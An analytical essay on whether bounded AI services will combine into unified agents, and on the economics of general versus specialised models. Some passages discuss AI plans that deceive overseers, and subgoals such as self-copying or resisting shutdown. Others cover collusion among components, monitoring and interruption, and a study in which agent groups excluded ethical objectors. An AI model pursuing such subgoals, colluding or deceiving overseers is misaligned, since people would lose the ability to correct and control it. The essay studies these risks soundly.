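### Agents inside the services model

Task-focused agents count as services in this model, and Drexler writes that even general, intelligent ones "are surely useful". Shah adds that systems trained by reinforcement learning count as services if they work in episodes that end.

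Drexler's argument is mainly about an opaque agent that contains every ability, modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the wider world. He argues that such an agent would add little to what services already provide. Yet he also expects people to build it "unless actively prevented", because so many want to and because advanced services would make it easier. So even if competition gives little reason to build such an agent, one may still be built. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes the agent will arrive late, in a world that already has powerful defensive services.

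The spread of task-focused agents since 2023 is weak evidence either way. Drexler's model includes them, and people who expect unified agents to win would also expect task-focused ones to come first.

This and Drexler's definitions make the thesis hard to test. He writes that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, so anyone who thinks an agent could offer services beyond the model has either misunderstood or rejected it. On that reading, almost any useful product will count as a service.

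The discussion under Shah's summary shows how hard it can be to tell a bounded service from an agent. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought that Drexler would consider curing cancer too broad a goal to be safe, and that people would have to divide it into narrower tasks. Shah thought that a planning system would still count as a service if its time and resources were limited.

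Drexler presented the model both as a description of how AI was developing and as a recommendation to keep developing it that way. If companies abandon the pattern, supporters can therefore answer critics who call the forecast a failure by saying that companies ignored the advice.

Two comparisons can still test Drexler's view. If buyers pay more for a system with a standing goal than for the same work done as a series of bounded tasks, at similar cost and risk, he is wrong about what they value. If integrated systems keep replacing ones assembled from parts on the same tasks, as Shah predicted, Drexler is wrong about how systems will be structured. The number of products marketed as agents can't settle either question.

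### What Drexler changed after language models

In 2019, Drexler gave difficulty as a second reason to doubt that companies would build general agents. A general agent would need every function that a collection of services needs, including the ability to develop new services. Its builders would also have to combine these functions in a single self-directed system, and Drexler found the rewards for doing so "difficult to see".

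Large language models brought many abilities together in one system, largely as a side effect of learning to predict text. In 2023, Drexler revisited his report and conceded that these models showed how one system could have broad abilities, which weakened his argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agentic systems might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people seemed likely to develop them. If such systems are easier to build, his case depends much more on the claim that they wouldn't be worth having.

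He maintained that claim. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than systems of task-focused ones. He attributed the interest in unitary agents to habit, thinking of AI in human terms, and bragging rights. He also argued that adapting a general model to a particular role often gave better, cheaper and more reliable results than using it unadapted.

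Two of his other remarks in 2023 fit the services model less well. He wrote that language models lack goals of their own but can readily play the part of an agent that has them, including a dangerous one. He also said that although developers try to make models smaller and faster, better models attract more demand. People then run more copies and use more computing power in total, so saving computation on each task doesn't limit what AI does overall.

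He also expected the most versatile services to do what a well-behaved general agent would do. A person would state an aim, and the service would interpret it and direct other models to carry it out. The service would differ from an agent internally, in that developers could monitor and replace its parts. Customers might not be able to tell which kind of system they were using, and might not care.

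In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of later essays, Drexler restates the idea without relying on narrow models. He treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to tasks rather than an entity with an agenda. He models large projects on the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. In his version, several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's, and people choose among the plans with advice from other systems. This fits his 2019 argument that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

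A bounded service does its job well by finishing on time with as few resources as possible, and it has no use for more once the task is done. Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself. He argues that such goals depend on how people design systems and set tasks, and that high ability doesn't require them. Developers select models for how well they perform, whereas evolution selected animals for survival.

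He cites the dominance of systems with many components, the central role of orchestration, and the mostly task-focused behaviour of so-called agentic workflows as evidence that AI is moving his way. The first two trends concern how developers connect the parts. A system built this way may still keep running after a task is over, since an orchestrator can pursue a standing goal through many bounded jobs. The third trend is more relevant, but it describes what companies do today, which may change once longer-running systems become reliable.

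Drexler also writes that his framework is not an exercise in prediction, though he counts these trends in its favour. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, writes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler is trying to make readers aware of what AI they could build, and is neither straightforwardly predicting how people will build it nor quite prescribing how they should. This helps anyone planning for advanced AI, but it does less to establish what competition will favour. Cotton-Barratt also notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents even if they already had many powerful non-agent systems.

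### Barak's intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different way to separate intelligence from agency, without dividing the work among specialists. He compares intelligence to physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram load for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker than Liashchuk, but he is stronger than her when he drives a forklift. Strength in this sense belongs to the driver and machine together, and the machine doesn't need plans of its own.

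A pretrained language model could play the same part for thinking. Developers train it to predict how a sequence continues, and many problems fit that form. Given a year of physics papers, for example, a good enough model could predict the contents of the next one. The driver might be a person or an AI agent, which developers can make by fine-tuning or prompting the same model.

In the comments, Barak estimated that the pretrained predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" turning it into a chatbot. Training can take trillions of small steps, and a system that had to act in the world and wait for a reward before each one would never finish. If more computation brings more intelligence, most of the intelligence must come from a large model trained on static data. This directly challenges the part of Gwern's case that relies on agents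 learning faster, though Barak said the argument was about specialisation, not which kind of AI would win. Barak expected people to build useful agents, did not think a human must always approve their actions, and did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

If the adapter takes only 0.1% of the computation, a second agent built on the same model needs about a thousandth as much computation as the first. Many people could then build powerful agents. Barak considered a world of many agents with competing objectives more likely than one with a single dominant agent, but added that it might not be any safer.

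The 99.9% figure dates from 2023. Developers have since put a much larger share of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, so the adapter is no longer so light. Barak's general point may still hold, because reinforcement learning still starts from a model that has learned most of what it knows by prediction.

One commenter on *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* agreed that predictors were mostly intelligent without being agents, but replied that they were very easy to turn into agents and that competition would push people to do it. Barak had already accepted that the conversion was easy. The claim about competition is more plausible for agents with a task to finish than for agents with a standing goal. But if some buyer wants an agent with a standing goal, it would be cheap to supply by Barak's arithmetic, since the expensive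 part of the system is already there.

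## The case that services combine into agent-like systems

A third position holds that a collection of services can come to act like an agent while every service in it stays bounded. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests in one sentence that a system of tool AIs might acquire the properties of an agent even if each part is a specialised tool. If so, agent-like systems could emerge without a commercial reason to build a unified agent, as long as companies had reasons to connect the services they already use and to supervise the connections less closely.

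Drexler wanted research on how to keep systems of services from behaving like agents. He expected that even if every part had a goal with limits on time and resources, the system as a whole would still tend to develop, through a kind of evolution, aims such as gaining resources.

### When several agents act as one

He nevertheless argued that a group of agents doesn't generally behave like a single agent with one goal. Suppose the travel company has one service that books flights and another that books hotels, and they share a budget. Each can spend modestly or overspend, and the company scores them on how much travellers like the results.

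| | Both spend modestly | One overspends | Both overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 3 each | 5 for the overspender, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Combined score | 6 | 5 | 2 |

If the company scores the services separately, each does better by overspending, whatever the other does, so both overspend and each scores 1. A single agent trying to raise both scores would never choose this, because each service could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

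One of Drexler's readers pointed out that some other systems of agents do behave like a single maximiser. If the company gives both services the combined score, each does best by spending modestly, and the pair makes the same choices as one agent trying to maximise the total. An owner who cares about the whole trip has an obvious reason to score them this way. But the pair resembles an agent only within the scope of the score, so if the score covers one trip, the pair acts like an agent with only that trip to arrange.

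### A plan maker and a plan executor

Wei Dai asked Rohin Shah why someone couldn't join a planning service to one that carries out plans. The question was partly about Drexler's hope that strong defences would be in place before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai saw no reason to expect dangerous agents to take that long if anyone could connect the two services to each other and to the internet as soon as they existed.

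Shah replied with a simple version of the pair. A plan maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan. A plan executor carries out the next step of a plan already under way. Each is a bounded service, but together they could work through almost any long task. Even so, Shah couldn't see where any long-term optimisation would come from. He concluded that the pair would have no convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims, such as gaining resources or preventing a shutdown, that help with almost any larger goal.

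Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who had stopped optimising plans for human readers and fed them straight to a machine. If someone told the plan maker to cure cancer, an hour might be long enough for it to devise a plan that involves deceiving the people who might stop it, or even one that causes human extinction. The time limit restricts how long the planner thinks, but not how long the plan takes or what it does to the world.

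Shah conceded that his earlier statement was wrong. He now thought the dangerous subgoals could still exist, but "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. For example, an executor might copy files to a second data centre because the plan includes that step, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

Shah still thought this was an easier problem, though he couldn't fully explain why. A planner would produce such subgoals only if someone told it to maximise an outcome, and a user could ask for something more modest and expect a sensible interpretation. The plan passes from one service to another, so a person can read it on the way, or another service can compare it with a model of what people approve of. A unified agent might keep its plan inside a network that nobody can read, and might resist attempts to change its goal. Shah admitted that people wouldn't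 necessarily make these checks just because they were easier, but hoped the checks would become normal practice if they were easy enough.

The protection this gives depends on how much of the plan a reader sees and how often. A step that reads "persuade the hospital to share its records" leaves the executor to choose the means. If the plan maker revises its plan every hour, a year-long project produces 8,760 versions, and a harmful strategy could develop through revisions that each look reasonable. A second AI system could compare the versions and report what had changed, although Dai's hurried builder would presumably skip this check too. Nobody can currently do the same with the internal reasoning of a neural network.

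### The redundant chief executive

Ngo describes how a company might end up acting on plans that nobody reads. One AI advises its chief executive on strategy and another carries the strategy out. Once the chief executive can't improve on either AI's work, the company has no reason to keep paying a chief executive. The narrow systems then consolidate into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may well give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

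A company already has a standing goal, so it is a more plausible source of one for an AI system than any technical advantage of agents. Its executives have always interpreted that goal, and sometimes ignored it, when dealing with particular problems. If the company replaces them with AI services one at a time, each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency saving, and nobody has to decide to build a unified agent.

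Shah expected AI to take over decisions that need a quick response, as in surgery or combat. He thought people would keep nearly all the important strategic decisions, because people are averse to risk and safety researchers were already warning against handing over control. He expected this to last at least until problems on the scale of curing cancer or ending global poverty had been solved. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, whose directions he basically always follows after checking that they don't lead onto a closed road. He also anticipated the objection that companies with AI chief executives would outcompete the rest. He answered that a human check need not slow a company much, since the AI does most of the thinking and the person only has to confirm that the result makes sense.

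Ngo replied that a person in this position is hardly in the loop at all. The AI acts on its own while someone stands ready to stop it, much as a chief executive runs a company under a board of directors. Ngo regards chief executives as the most maximiser-like humans because they have clear measures of success and an extremely wide range of actions, from entering new countries to influencing politics. If an AI did the job well, Ngo thought, people might have no idea whether it cared about moral limits or observed them only while public opinion required it.

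Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but he thought people had significantly more control over human chief executives, whom a board can dismiss, than they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

Shah has the stronger argument about competition. If the human check takes little effort, a rival gains little by dropping it. But the check takes little effort because the person does so little of the thinking, which also means they may not recognise a bad plan. Under competition, people could therefore keep approving every major decision while having little control over it.

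### The overseer

In Ngo's other route, a company already has many effective services, but someone or something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo thought this would require a broad understanding of the world. The company might train an overseer to do it. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them, and by assumption some combination of those services can do most complex tasks.

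An overseer is an orchestrator with a very wide remit. The travel company's orchestrator needs information about flights, hotels and receipts, and its task ends when the traveller gets home. An overseer that allocates services across a whole business has to start projects, monitor them and adjust them, sometimes over years. Ngo accepted that developers could train many services in short episodes, which would keep them focused on the task at hand, but thought an overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes.

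Shah didn't think broad understanding was the problem, since Drexler's translation service has it too. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, but thought people could still monitor which services the overseer called on for which tasks and limit the information each one received. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. They agreed that the dispute then depended on whether the overseer's work could be divided well enough to compete. Ngo doubted it could, for the same reasons he doubted it for essay writing.

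### Drexler's open agencies

In 2023, Drexler proposed a way to compose services for large projects without creating an overseer of this kind. He called the result an open agency, using "agency" as in "government agency". It separates the functions that a unitary agent would combine.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Exist inside the agent | People supply them as prompts |
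| Plans | May be hidden and unreadable | Several models propose them, and others criticise and compare them |
| Actions | The agent carries out its own plan | Various task-focused agents take small steps, with budgets and schedules |
| Control | People confront one powerful system | Independent monitors report results, and people revise the plan |

Most proposed plans go unused. A model that writes ten plans for a factory has done its job even if people reject all ten, so it has no unfinished task that would give it a reason to resist. Drexler also thought that plans would have to be fairly explicit, because other components must be able to act on them, and that people could reject any plan with a poor explanation.

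Drexler's proposal separates roles, but he says that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them, so the success of general models doesn't count against the proposal. He accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic for playing a board game or driving a car, tasks that one person would do and that need quick decisions. His proposal is meant for work that takes many skills over a long period, such as developing a drug or building a factory. He argues that merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks for such work.

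His small-scale example is travel planning, in which an AI proposes itineraries, a person chooses one, and the bounded task is to make the reservations. The travel company described at the beginning could work this way with a single foundation model in every role. But it could no longer rebook a cancelled flight at three in the morning unless the manager had approved a rule for cancellations in advance.

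A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that having many components doesn't make a system's goals easy to change, and wanted an analysis of particular designs. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many components, but their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The objection seems right, and corporations are an especially awkward example for Drexler because he models his agencies on human institutions. A department with separate planners, auditors and project managers can still defend its budget for decades. Drexler would reply that its staff have careers to protect, whereas AI components need not have such ambitions. That removes one cause of institutional inertia, but customers and suppliers who depend on a project will still resist its cancellation.

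Giving AI components separate roles also protects people only if the components don't collude against them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers that collusion requires a shared improper goal, while his designs set competitors, critics and monitors against one another.

### General ability from a network

The composites discussed so far all have a designer. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what might happen without one. They hypothesize that AI able to do everything people routinely do may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents none of which has that ability alone.

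They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes up the results. No single agent could have produced the report alone. A larger network could do the same for many kinds of work, with agents finding or buying the skills they lack, perhaps without a central orchestrator.

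Frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialised models may still cost slightly less even if frontier models become much cheaper. Developers also surround models with software designed for a particular field, which can make them worse at other work. This creates a large market of specialists and a growing demand for systems that send each task to the right one. The density of the resulting network depends on the cost of connecting agents. Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking AI systems to data and tools, reduce that cost. If it falls almost to zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

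Another part of the argument is out of date. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours, which made it natural to look for general ability in groups of models. Individual models now complete much longer tasks. This weakens the claim that general ability will appear in networks first, but the reasons to connect agents remain. The hypothesis also doesn't require the agents to be different models. Copies of one model could coordinate especially well, since they can exchange information very quickly and are less likely to have conflicting aims.

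Drexler had already predicted general ability in a network, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and such ability doesn't make the network an agent. They distinguish two forms of organisation, markets and companies. In a market, prices coordinate participants who have their own purposes, and together they can do things that none of them planned. A company is closer to an agent, because it can hold a position and follow a strategy that differ from those of its members. A patchwork could take either form, and a fully automated company would be an example of the second. The economic case for specialists and routers is a reason to expect the market to grow. It is a much weaker reason to expect the market to turn into one enormous company, although a group of agents that outcompeted its rivals might come to dominate.

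Tomašev and colleagues partly agree with Drexler that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single one, since people can record and regulate what passes between the parts. They are less confident about collusion. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by responding to one another's market behaviour, so restricting communication may not be enough to prevent collusion. They also worry that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, which would give customers a reason to choose agents with fewer checks unless the market rewarded certified ones.

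### Well-behaved parts and the whole

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group can pursue a goal more single-mindedly than its members would. The team, mostly at Anthropic, gave the same twelve jobs to single agents and to groups of agents built on the same model. In ten of the jobs, the agents acted as a consultancy for clients with goals such as raising profits at a regional bank. The researchers based these jobs on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software projects in which the best business result conflicted with avoiding harm, such as a news recommender that would get more views by promoting misinformation.

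With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups served the business goals better than the single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal scored the groups' proposals 0.38 out of 1 for ethics on average, and the single agents' proposals 0.72. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs such as web searches or financial projections tended not to consider the ethics of the project. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but the others ignored them, left them out of later emails and finished the proposal without them.

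Nobody designed the groups to exclude objectors, which supports the worry that a composite can have tendencies its builders never chose. But the effect depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in a project on treating sepsis, but didn't change in the news project. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. The groups also stopped once they had delivered their work, so the experiment provides evidence about how a composite pursues the goal it has but doesn't test whether it would acquire a lasting one.

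### What would make a composite a unified agent

Forty specialist models under an overseer could act as a single agent, so the number of models in a system doesn't show whether it is a unified agent. More useful questions are who sets the system's goals, what persists between its tasks and who can stop it.

In a well-bounded composite, people decide what the system works on next. The orchestrator may divide a trip into twelve subtasks, but it starts only when the manager requests a trip. If it instead tries to reduce the year's travel costs by searching staff calendars for trips it could arrange, it has a standing goal, even though each booking is a bounded task. A system that includes people can still set its own objectives. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that does this and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as those that require physical work. They would still count it as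 a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

Persistence matters because it can undo the limits on each service. Ngo asked Shah whether a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if it could. Shah said it would, and the hope was that it couldn't find and use many before its time ran out. A composite of services can weaken that protection if each run inherits the computing power or logins that earlier runs obtained. A thousand one-hour tasks can then accomplish what one such task could not. Keeping a record of which hotels an engineer dislikes is fairly harmless, but money, access rights and unfinished plans deserve more attention. A company can make these expire at the end of each task.

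Stopping a composite is harder than stopping a program, because the orchestrator may already have passed work to others. If the manager halts it at noon, another company's agent may still buy the tickets at five past. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an authorised person can interrupt all of them and safely resume the work if the alarm was false. The company also needs to be able to work without the system while it is stopped. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to arrange a trip, it can still switch the system off, but no one will be left to arrange its engineers' travel.

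## Whether one general model is cheaper than many specialised ones

Of the four changes that turned the travel company's services into an agent, sharing one model is the easiest to price, and Barnett's criticism of Drexler begins with it. Barnett took Drexler to expect that developers would train a new model for each task. If they did, automation would spread slowly through the economy, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. But once training an adequate model takes about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, training a new one for every task is extremely wasteful.

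Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. In the example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whether it is translating text, stacking boxes or driving a car. A developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but the second costs another $1 trillion with separate systems and only $1 billion with the general model.

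| Tasks automated | Separate systems | General model, then adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The saving depends on how the trillion dollars is split between the general model and each adaptation. If each cost $500 billion, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, a little over half the $10 trillion for ten separate models. Barnett's split looks more realistic, since a general model can often take on a new task with only a paragraph of instructions.

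But the last column of the table is consistent with specialised models, since a developer who spends the extra $1 billion may well end up with one that is fine-tuned for translation and bad at everything else. Barnett's arithmetic is a strong argument against training each system from scratch, but it doesn't settle whether companies will use the general model directly or use narrower models that developers have made from it.

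### Hanson on lumps

Barnett expected an economy with such a model to go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. He called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what the economist Robin Hanson had predicted. *How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy when most progress comes in a few large steps, which could put one AI team far ahead of the rest. Tasks are lumpy when it is much cheaper for one system to do many of them than to split them up. Hanson thought innovation was rarely lumpy, and he read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

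Much of *How Lumpy AI Services?* is a comparison with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalist firms to merge until a few giants ran everything. Economists have since found that firms tend to do work themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were repeating Marx and Engels's mistake and, like beginners, overestimating how easy it is to build large software systems with little structure.

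The comparison doesn't really answer Barnett. Coordination and contracts affect who should own a service, but Barnett's argument concerns a fixed cost, which one supplier can spread over thousands of otherwise unconnected customers. Barnett expected that only a few firms could afford the best general models, and accepted that this was compatible with Drexler's view. A few companies could train the models while many small firms adapted them and sold the services.

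Hanson has the better case on how suddenly general ability arrives. Barnett conceded that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He also guessed that a model that could automate nearly everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation than one that could barely automate a few valuable tasks. Even the low end of that range leaves room for many generations of models, each a little more useful than the last.

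### The break-even volume

Barnett still expected many AI systems to be specialised, because training a model is a one-time cost, while running it costs money every time. Large general models cost more to run, so a developer who has fine-tuned one for a single task has a reason to compress it until its performance is only just acceptable. Barnett thought a translation system could probably be compressed a lot, but an AI chief executive might need so much general ability that compressing it wouldn't be worthwhile.

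A company can work out how much use would justify a specialist. Let F be the fixed cost of building it, s the cost of each task it performs, and g the cost of the same task on a general model. For N tasks, the specialist costs F + sN and the general model costs gN. The two are equal when

N = F / (g − s).

Suppose a specialist costs $200,000 to build and 2 cents per task to run, while a general model costs 10 cents per task. The specialist saves 8 cents per task, so it pays for itself after 2.5 million tasks. That would take 250 years for a travel company that arranges 10,000 trips a year, but only 25 days for a booking website that handles 100,000 requests a day.

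| General model's cost per task | Specialist's saving | Break-even volume | Time at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 8 cents | 2.5 million | 250 days |
| 5 cents | 3 cents | 6.7 million | 1.8 years |
| 3 cents | 1 cent | 20 million | 5.5 years |
| 2 cents | none | never | never |

Halving the general model's price more than doubles the break-even volume, because the specialist's saving per task falls by more than half. If the price halves after the company has done 1.25 million tasks, the specialist has recovered only $100,000 of its upfront cost and needs another 3.3 million tasks to recover the rest. Cheaper computing also lowers the specialist's running cost, but this offsets only part of the effect. If both running costs halve, the saving is 4 cents per task and the break-even volume is 5 million tasks.

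The comparison also depends on how often each model makes mistakes. If the specialist makes one more error than the general model in every 1,000 tasks, and each error costs $50 to fix, that adds 5 cents to the cost of every task. The specialist's saving falls from 8 cents to 3 cents, the same effect as halving the general model's price. A specialist that makes fewer errors than the general model saves money on corrections, and may be worth buying even if it costs more to run. If the task changes enough to need new training, the company has to pay part of F again.

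### Small models inside agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, make the best-known case for specialised models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that most of an agent's calls to its language model are repetitive and narrow. For example, an agent might use a large general-purpose model to fill in the same form several thousand times a day. The program that reads the form needs it in one format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning.

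They call a model "small" if it runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They put the delay, energy use and computation involved in serving a 7-billion-parameter model at between a tenth and a thirtieth of those for a model with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours of processor time, so F can be low if the company already has the data.

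An agent's own calls can supply the data for training specialised models. The company starts by running the agent on a large model, records the calls and groups the ones that recur. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples and has removed private information, it fine-tunes a small model on each group and switches those calls to it. Specialised models therefore replace the general one, one group of calls at a time, whereas Shah had predicted that integrated systems would gradually replace collections of services.

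Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an open-source agent that imitates a software company. Their estimates for two other open-source agents were 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These are judgements based on what each agent uses its model for. The team didn't switch the calls to small models and measure the results. They would leave less predictable work, such as designing a program's architecture or recovering from an unfamiliar error, to large models, so a general model would still make many of the important decisions.

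They concede that hosting everything centrally may be cheaper, and that the question is still open. A supplier with millions of customers can keep a general model busy all day, while a company's private specialist may sit idle most of the time. Suppose the specialist would cost a tenth as much per task if both models' machines were fully used. If the specialist's machine is busy only a tenth as much of the time as the general model's, that advantage disappears. The company also has to employ someone to keep the specialist running.

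NVIDIA promised to publish all correspondence about the paper, but its page has only one exchange, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. In his friendly letter, Alexei Novikov adds that many financial institutions can't send personal data or business secrets to an outside supplier's model. That is a good reason to run a model privately, even at a much higher price. But a bank can also run a general model on its own machines, so the need for privacy doesn't require a specialised one.

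Some specialised models exist only to support a general one. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor design, describes small models that work alongside a frontier model. One kind, a guard, sorts messages into a fixed set of categories. Another predicts the next few words that one particular large model will produce. According to *Exstill*, small models trained for such jobs can match far larger ones at a fraction of the cost. These small models share the work with the large model but don't compete with it for the main task.

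### Tests of fine-tuned models

The comparisons from 2026 show that small specialists can match frontier models on narrow tasks, but the result depends heavily on which frontier model is used. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846. The gap between the two large models was bigger than the gap between the small model and either of them.

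*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that tuned models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people or things in a text are connected. The small models had trained on the task, while the large ones received instructions and a list of permitted labels but no worked examples. The comparison is slightly unfair to the large models, because a company could put a few examples in the prompt, and these can improve results. The small models' performance is still impressive, since the largest of them needs less than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

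*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) comes closer to the calculation a business would make. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model that grades transcripts. At 10,000 transcripts a day, the model cost 46% to 76% less than paying a supplier for each one. Compared with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, it saved $3,480 a month, or about 1.2 cents per transcript. If the model cost $20,000 to build, it would pay for itself in about six months. At $200,000, it would take almost five years, and very few companies would expect to still be using the same model by then.

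The system also had a serious fault. One of its jobs was to decide whether each case passed or failed. It was right 90.6% of the time, but it answered "pass" in all 53 test cases and so missed all five failures. Its lower cost would not have helped a company that needed to find failures. On another label, twenty artificial examples of difficult cases raised its accuracy to 100%, so the fault may be cheap to fix. But someone has to notice it first, and a good average score can make it easy to miss.

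At low volumes, a specialised model saves too little money to matter much. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) compares the cost of a 7-billion-parameter medical system with that of two general models on 10,000 cases a year. The medical system costs $72, Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $110 and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $128. A hospital would therefore save at most $56 a year, less than the cost of an afternoon of an engineer's time, although the paper calls the difference material. Accuracy or privacy might still justify the specialised system.

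Small models also have trouble with some of the work that Belcak and colleagues want to give them. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes how they may call a tool with a plausible name that doesn't exist, an error that can then spread through the rest of an agent system. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) found more failures when small models worked inside agents than when they answered directly. They can be wrong or run out of time in either setting, but inside an agent they can also use up their budget on repeated steps or produce output with the wrong structure. Good results on single questions therefore don't show that a small model can handle 60% of an agent's calls.

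### Sending each request to the right model

A company that uses several models has to decide which one gets each request. A component called a router can make this choice, in theory sending easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. *LLMRank* (2025) reports a router whose answers were only 1.8% worse than GPT-4's at about a twelfth of the cost. The test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that cost about 24 times as much as the router's cheapest model. With a price gap that wide, even a fairly crude router can save a lot of money.

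*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, had less encouraging results. It compared ten routing methods using about 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 sets of questions. Routers chose among 20 small models of similar size in one part of the test, and among 13 leading models with very different prices in the other. The main baseline was the single model with the best average accuracy, which the researchers could identify only after seeing all the results.

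No model was best at everything. Some of the small ones led in mathematics and others in programming, which fits the case for specialisation. Yet several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model, and they couldn't reliably reduce costs without losing accuracy. Part of the problem was the hardest questions. On the 12% of questions that at most three of the small models answered correctly, two of the best routers chose a correct model less than a quarter of the time. A perfect router would have done far better, so the routers were failing to select specialists that could answer correctly.

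The baseline is a little harsh, since a company choosing a single model doesn't know in advance which will perform best. The test also uses unpredictable requests, whereas the travel company doesn't need a clever router to send receipts to the receipts program. Li and colleagues found that the leading routing methods did about as well as assigning each set of questions to the model that was best at it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from distinguishing broad categories, such as mathematics and programming. Specialised models therefore have a better chance in a fixed workflow than in a chat window where a customer might ask for anything.

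### Cheap general models

The general model's price, g, has also become much harder to beat. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine sets of tests on office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It also reports the average cost per test task. All the models below are general, and the scores are for their highest effort settings.

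| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 |

The figure for Fable comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Fable costs about 190 times as much per task as Ember, a much wider gap than the ten- to thirtyfold saving that Belcak and colleagues attribute to small models. Fable scores much higher, so the two aren't interchangeable, but for work that Ember can do well, a company can save most of the money without building a specialist.

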